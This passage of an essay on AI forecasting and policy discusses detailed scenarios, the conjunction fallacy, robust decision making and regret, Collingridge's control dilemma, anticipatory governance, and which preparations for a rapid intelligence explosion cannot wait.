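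The order of inventions now looks like a bigger problem. Hanson assumed that when ems arrived, other AI would be less than halfway to human ability. Since then, language models have learned to do a great deal of skilled work, and nobody has emulated a human brain. The wage argument may still hold, because software that can do a job is as easy to copy as an em. Epoch AI, a research group, similarly argues that AI able to replace people at every task could push human wages below subsistence if something essential, such as land, remained scarce. Hanson's earlier *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* suggests that such a fall might be hard to foresee. In its model, wages first rise, because machines make people more productive at the jobs they keep, and fall only later, when machines take over most jobs.

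The chapters on ems' friendships and families are less likely to survive, since they depend on the workers having human minds.

### Why detailed scenarios persuade

Adding details to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely to come true. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it. The chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step plausible may not notice that the whole scenario will probably not happen.

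The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called a related mistake the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In 1982 they questioned professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though the first forecast would be true whenever the second was. The invasion gave people a reason for suspending relations that they might not have thought of themselves.

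Detailed scenarios can still be useful. Kahn's and Wack's helped people find weaknesses in their plans, and even an unlikely scenario can do that. The 33% is also the chance of one particular sequence, and other sequences could lead to the same outcome. Someone who considers the age of em improbable may still think it likely that human wages will fall, because other kinds of AI could have the same effect. To estimate the chance of an outcome, a forecaster has to add up the chances of all the routes to it, including those that no published scenario describes.

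### Choosing a policy without a best forecast

Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the model that links actions to them. In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed robust decision making for such cases. Analysts start with a policy and use a computer to test it in thousands of possible futures. They find the futures in which it does badly, change the policy to protect against them, and test it again. They want a policy that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in the most likely one. The US government used the method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, where future rainfall and demand for water were both in dispute.

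Analysts often measure a policy's regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best available policy. Suppose a government must decide whether to build a large system of retraining and income support before it knows how fast automation will displace workers. The table scores each result out of 100, with the regret in brackets. The expected result assumes a 60% chance of slow change, 30% of moderate change and 10% of rapid change.

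| Policy | Slow change | Moderate change | Rapid change | Expected result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 (0) | 80 (0) | 10 (50) | 85 | 50 |
| Build now | 80 (20) | 70 (10) | 60 (0) | 75 | 20 |

A government that trusts those probabilities should wait, but one that doesn't may prefer to build now, because that limits its largest possible regret to 20 points instead of 50. Analysts can also calculate how likely rapid change must be for the answer to change. If slow change remains twice as likely as moderate change, building now has the better expected result when the chance of rapid change is above 25%. Officials who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 25%.

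However, someone has to choose which futures to include, and adding a far-fetched one in which waiting leads to disaster could make almost any precaution look wise. The scores also depend on today's values, which people may no longer hold after a transition.

Often the best policy is one that the government can adjust as it learns. For example, it could pass a law now that starts a small program and expands it if unemployment rises past a set level. Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on signs that would prompt planners to reconsider, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. They think workforce policy can respond to observed effects, but safety measures should be based on what the technology can do.

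### Keeping choices correctable

Waiting for signs works only if people can still act once the signs appear. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that societies face a dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are clear, people have come to depend on it, and control is slow and expensive. An American city could easily have restricted cars in 1900 but had little reason to. By 1955 the congestion was obvious, but residents depended on driving.

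Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this, so he concentrated on making later control easier. He advised decision-makers to expect to be wrong, and to choose options whose faults would show up quickly and cost little to fix. For example, a country that builds several small power stations of different types can change its plans sooner than one that orders a series of identical large reactors that each take ten years to build.

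This flexibility has drawbacks and limits. The small stations may produce more expensive electricity, and some technologies, such as a railway network with a single gauge, are useful only if everyone commits to them. Some mistakes, such as releasing a pathogen that kills most people, cannot be corrected. People may also fail to recognize a mistake if the technology has changed their values. The Amish deliberate before they allow their members to use a new technology, as Andrews notes, but a country might struggle to do the same while its rivals adopted the technology.

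David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, developed a related approach called anticipatory governance. It combines imagining several plausible futures, discussing them with the public, and having social scientists work alongside laboratory researchers while designs can still change. In 2008 his centre helped organise a forum in which 74 people at six sites across the United States read scenarios about technologies for enhancing human abilities, questioned experts and wrote recommendations. Guston compares the approach to exercise, which makes people stronger even though they don't know what they will have to lift.

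It is much harder to tell whether a forum in 2008 made Americans better at responding to a later technology than to measure whether exercise has made someone stronger. Shala (2018), in *Foresight and Social Epistemology*, warns that the authority respected research institutions can lend such work is not evidence that its methods are valid.

### Whether preparation needs prediction

Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, later Guston's colleagues, took a similar view further, calling predictability irrelevant to preparing for the future. Bostrom's reply, that learning from experience and building resilient institutions both depend on prediction, is correct but incomplete.

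But the two sides are partly talking about different kinds of prediction. Crow and Sarewitz said that preparation does not require *accurate* prediction, and a town can sensibly pay for a fire brigade without knowing which building will burn. It only needs to know that there will be fires and that engines and hoses will help put them out. Robust decision making similarly requires some forecast of how each policy would perform in each future, though it does not require agreed probabilities.

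Bostrom accepts that flexible plans and quick reactions are often sensible, but he objects to relying on them alone because there may be traps that people can avoid only if they see them in advance. Foresight matters more when the first mistake would destroy a society than when people can correct their mistakes, as Britain did in the Second World War. Before the war, officials prepared for panic and made little provision for homelessness, but local authorities were able to improve their rest centres and billeting once the air raids had begun.

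### What cannot wait

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that once AI can do most research, it could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate how hard it would be to manage such a rapid transition, they imagine the events of the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, but the people handling it would think no faster than they did in 1962.

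They consider the reply that most of this can wait. On this view, if the first superintelligent AI does what people want, it can solve the other problems, and if it doesn't, those problems will hardly matter. They agree in some cases, such as searching by hand for new medicines, which will achieve little once AI can do it much faster. They also expect nanotechnology and ways of altering people's preferences to come late, so they think only a few experts should study these now.

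Other preparations can't wait, because some problems may arrive before AI can help solve them. A group might use fairly advanced AI to seize control of a country, and any superintelligence built there later would belong to that group. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and company directors serve for years, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may already be in office when it starts. Early rules can also last a long time. The last major international agreement on outer space has been in force for nearly 60 years. Governments could also remove purchasing and privacy rules that would stop officials from using good AI advice when they need it.

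Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both promise now to share the benefits of superintelligence, whichever builds it first, since a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth more to most people than a one-in-five chance of all of them. But a country that felt sure of winning would have little reason to agree. Suppose the winner keeps 80% and the loser gets 20%, and that a country values resources in proportion to their square root. A country would accept the deal only if it put its chance of winning below about 81%. Each country would also have to believe that the winner would keep its promise.

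In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They recommend building resilience and learning from experience, much as Crow and Sarewitz did. Their disagreement with forecasters who expect a faster transition is mostly about how quickly people will put AI's abilities to use, so rapid progress in those abilities doesn't settle it.

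Early rules may also be bad ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about regimes that lock in their values, but a treaty on the rights of digital minds, written before anyone understands such minds, could also lock in a mistake. Collingridge's advice would be to make such rules easy to revise. MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose an agreement to hold off, at least temporarily, from sending probes to settle other star systems, which fits this advice well because it would leave the decision to people who know more. Their proposal to put responsible people in charge is harder to carry out, because rivals for power will disagree about who is responsible.

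MacAskill and Moorhouse also admit that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next century would have missed many of its main challenges. They therefore focus much of their effort on preparations that could help with any problem, such as AI tools that check claims, make forecasts and advise on policy. But a tool that gives good strategic advice would also help someone planning a coup, so whether to build it depends partly on a forecast of who will use it.
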